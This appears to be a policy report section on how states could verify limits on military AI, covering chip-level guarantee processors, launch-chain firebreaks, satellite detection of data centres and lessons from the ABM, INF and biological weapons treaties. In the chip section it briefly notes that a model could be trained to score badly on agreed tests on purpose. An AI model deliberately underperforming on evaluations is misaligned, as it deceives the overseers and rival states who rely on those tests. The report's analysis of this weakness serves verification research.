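Limits might be easier to agree on before either side has much to protect, but governments rarely act that early. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper revised in May 2026, attributes the delay to secrecy. A leading state hides its work so that others cannot copy it. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge relative progress, so the leader finds out too late that a rival is catching up. By then the technology is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win. Canfil expects early limits to appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that have reason to think their lead will be short.

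Perry World House points to another obstacle, the desire to stay flexible while a technology is new, and cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*. Both arguments fit military AI. If American and Chinese AI are only months apart, the first argument implies that Washington should be unusually interested in early limits. Washington's policy in November was to keep the lead, which suggests that officials think they can make it last. Daley adds that a leader who expects a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to accept even a system that only warns rivals of large training runs.

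### What a rival could watch or visit

Conduct is often the easiest thing to check. Under an incidents agreement for naval drones, ships' crews could check compliance with radar and cameras. A promise to keep submarine-hunting drones out of agreed waters would do more to protect second-strike forces, but it would be harder to verify because the submarines' owner would have to find the drones.

Procedures and staffing are partly visible. A government could show visitors how many officers assess a warning, what training they receive and what they do when software and radar disagree. There is a precedent from the turn of the year 2000, when the American and Russian governments feared that computers would misread the date, and officers from both countries watched missile-warning data together in Colorado. The Americans chose what data to share, so the arrangement exposed little, and it gave each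 side someone to ask about a strange signal. But it lasted only a few weeks, in peacetime. Visitors who see careful officers at work still cannot tell who will be on duty in a war, or how long those officers will have to decide.

Employees could fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple methods with precedents, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. These proposals are meant for civilian AI companies, whereas an officer who told a foreign government about nuclear command software would risk a long prison sentence or worse.

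A physical safeguard in the launch chain would change less often than code. The firebreak that Kimball proposes could be a physical gap between warning computers and the launch network, which an order could cross only if a person turned a key or entered a code by hand. Inspectors could examine the cables, watch operators send a test message and confirm that it stopped at the gap, without having to read any software.

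The inspection would show a gap in this route, but there could be another, like the Soviet Union's secret Perimeter system. To rule out a second route, inspectors would have to trace the whole network, including the command posts that an attacker would most like to find. A demonstration on spare equipment at a neutral site would reveal less about the network, but it would also be weaker evidence. No nuclear-armed state appears to have offered a rival either kind of inspection.

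### Guarantees built into chips

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips for months, which gives inspectors physical equipment to track. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the chips themselves report how they are used.

The manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could count the AI chip's operations. When thousands of chips trained a model together, their guarantee processors would exchange authenticated messages and combine their counts. They could then use a secret key stored inside the enclosure to sign a statement, for example that the training used fewer than a certain number of operations. A rival could check the signature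 without seeing the model, its data or the exact count.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would erase the key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. Tampering could also blow microscopic fuses and ruin the chip. States could go further and program the guarantee processor to block forbidden work, or to stop the chip if its owner missed a regular security update.

With such chips, a state could prove how much computing it had used to train a particular model, roughly where its chips were, or how a model had scored on an agreed test. The test results would be the least reliable evidence, because developers might train a model to do badly on purpose.

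Rivals would also have to trust that devices were not tampered with during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest having inspectors take apart one in every thousand devices, chosen at random. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but only about a 1 percent chance if the state needed just ten. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a huge secret training project than a small military system.

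Chips outside the scheme are also a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Intelligence agencies could do better, but a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse would be hard to find.

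The technology is not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and concludes that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. If chip companies started in January 2027, the chips would be common between 2032 and 2035. Devices attached to existing chips might arrive sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would record a data centre's network traffic in a way that both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic.

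Even a perfect guarantee processor could not show how a classified nuclear command system works. A warning or planning program may be small enough to run on a few chips, or on ordinary processors that the scheme does not cover. A guarantee processor can verify a calculation, but it cannot detect whether an officer questions the result or approves it in five seconds. To verify human control, someone would first have to translate "a human decides" into a rule that a chip can check. The rival would also need proof that the chip it had approved was connected to the rest of the system, which would require inspecting the classified system itself.

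Aarne and Petrie consider putting the chips in drones and other military equipment, but call the idea quite speculative. A state could stop reporting at any moment, or swap in an unrestricted chip when war began. Nuclear planners would also object that any device a rival helped design might contain a hidden way to disable their forces.

### What happened to three treaties

Past agreements show how rivals behave when they have better means of checking, and when they have none.

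| Treaty | What it limited | How members checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Soviet and American missile defences, to two sites each and later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Their own satellites and radars | 1972 to 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Banned Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, as well as their own intelligence | 1988 to 2019 |
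| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans developing, making or storing biological weapons | No inspections | Since 1975 |

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that President Nixon's negotiators sought disarmament, stability and American advantage together in the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty prohibited radars of that kind. Moscow first called it a station for tracking spacecraft, then admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. Monitoring had exposed the Soviet violation, but it could not keep the United States in the treaty. President George W. Bush wanted defences that the treaty prohibited, to protect against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, so he gave six months' notice and withdrew in June 2002.

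The INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. Coe and Vaynman describe how American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. The two sides instead stationed inspectors at one missile plant in each country, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting its strength.

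The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. American officials say that Russia later tested a new cruise missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Washington also had a reason to leave unrelated to cheating, since China had never joined and was building many missiles of this type.

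The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of the three to an agreement about software. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and it can fit in a small building. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans still had a secret one until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991.

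Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the result in 2001, saying that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose secrets in biodefence and industry, which is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Sceptics think the larger problem comes after a violation. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act against cheating because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the INF accusation and the American withdrawal fit this argument, but Krasnoyarsk fits it less well because the Soviet Union eventually tore down the radar under American pressure. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and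 that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

The three cases do not isolate the effect of inspections, because states accept inspections most readily when they have little to hide. But they do show that when nobody can check compliance with a treaty, a state that complies cannot prove it. An agreement about warning software would have the same weakness.

### Does fast change make agreements obsolete?

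According to Lawfare, new technologies emerge too quickly for diplomats and technical experts to write rules for them. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) similarly argues that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations. Perry World House's reply, that militaries absorb technology slowly, is more convincing for some rules than for others.

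A limit on computing goes out of date quickly, while a rule that a person must turn a key before a missile can launch does not depend on trends in computing or algorithms. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so after two years a threshold set just below today's largest model would be about 16 times too low to single out the largest ones. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let developers do dangerous things with less computing. Negotiators would then have to lower the threshold, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

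Broad wording can also help a rule last. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) finds that international law often copes well with new technology, and that trying to remove every ambiguity can make the law harder to apply. The ABM Treaty shows the risk of relying on ambiguity. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the text allowed it to develop and test space-based defences using technology that had not existed in 1972. Many senators and some of the treaty's negotiators disagreed. But the treaty lasted another 17 years, and neither its end nor that of the INF Treaty came about because the terms no longer fitted the weapons.

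The reply that armies absorb new technology slowly therefore works best for rules on what people and equipment must do. But slow absorption does not make those rules easier to check, because an army can replace the software in an old control room overnight.

### Which commitments a rival could check

The table sorts possible commitments by what a rival could verify, assuming that both governments cooperate with the method.

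| Commitment | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Drones identify themselves and keep their distance | Now, with radar and cameras |
| The other side staffs an incident channel | Now, by sending test messages |
| States declare their largest data centres | Mostly now, with satellites and power records |
| Trained officers assess every nuclear warning | Partly now, through visits and joint exercises, but only in peacetime |
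| A hand-operated gap separates warning computers from launch orders | Perhaps, if states allow inspections, though a second route could stay hidden |
| Large training runs stay below a computing limit | Perhaps in the 2030s, if the new chips work and few others stay hidden |
| An armed drone waits for an operator's approval | No reliable method, especially in wartime |
| Software does not shape the advice that leaders receive about nuclear use | No, it rests on self-interest |
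| Software never decides to launch nuclear weapons | No, it rests on self-interest |

A promise that rests on self-interest can still last. CNAS (2022) notes that states have sometimes held back from using certain weapons even in total war. A ban on automated launch could also last, since most nuclear-armed states would gain little by breaking it.

Rules on software that warns and advises leaders are less likely to last, because such software is useful and easy to hide. Armed forces are also far more likely to adopt it than a machine that launches missiles by itself.
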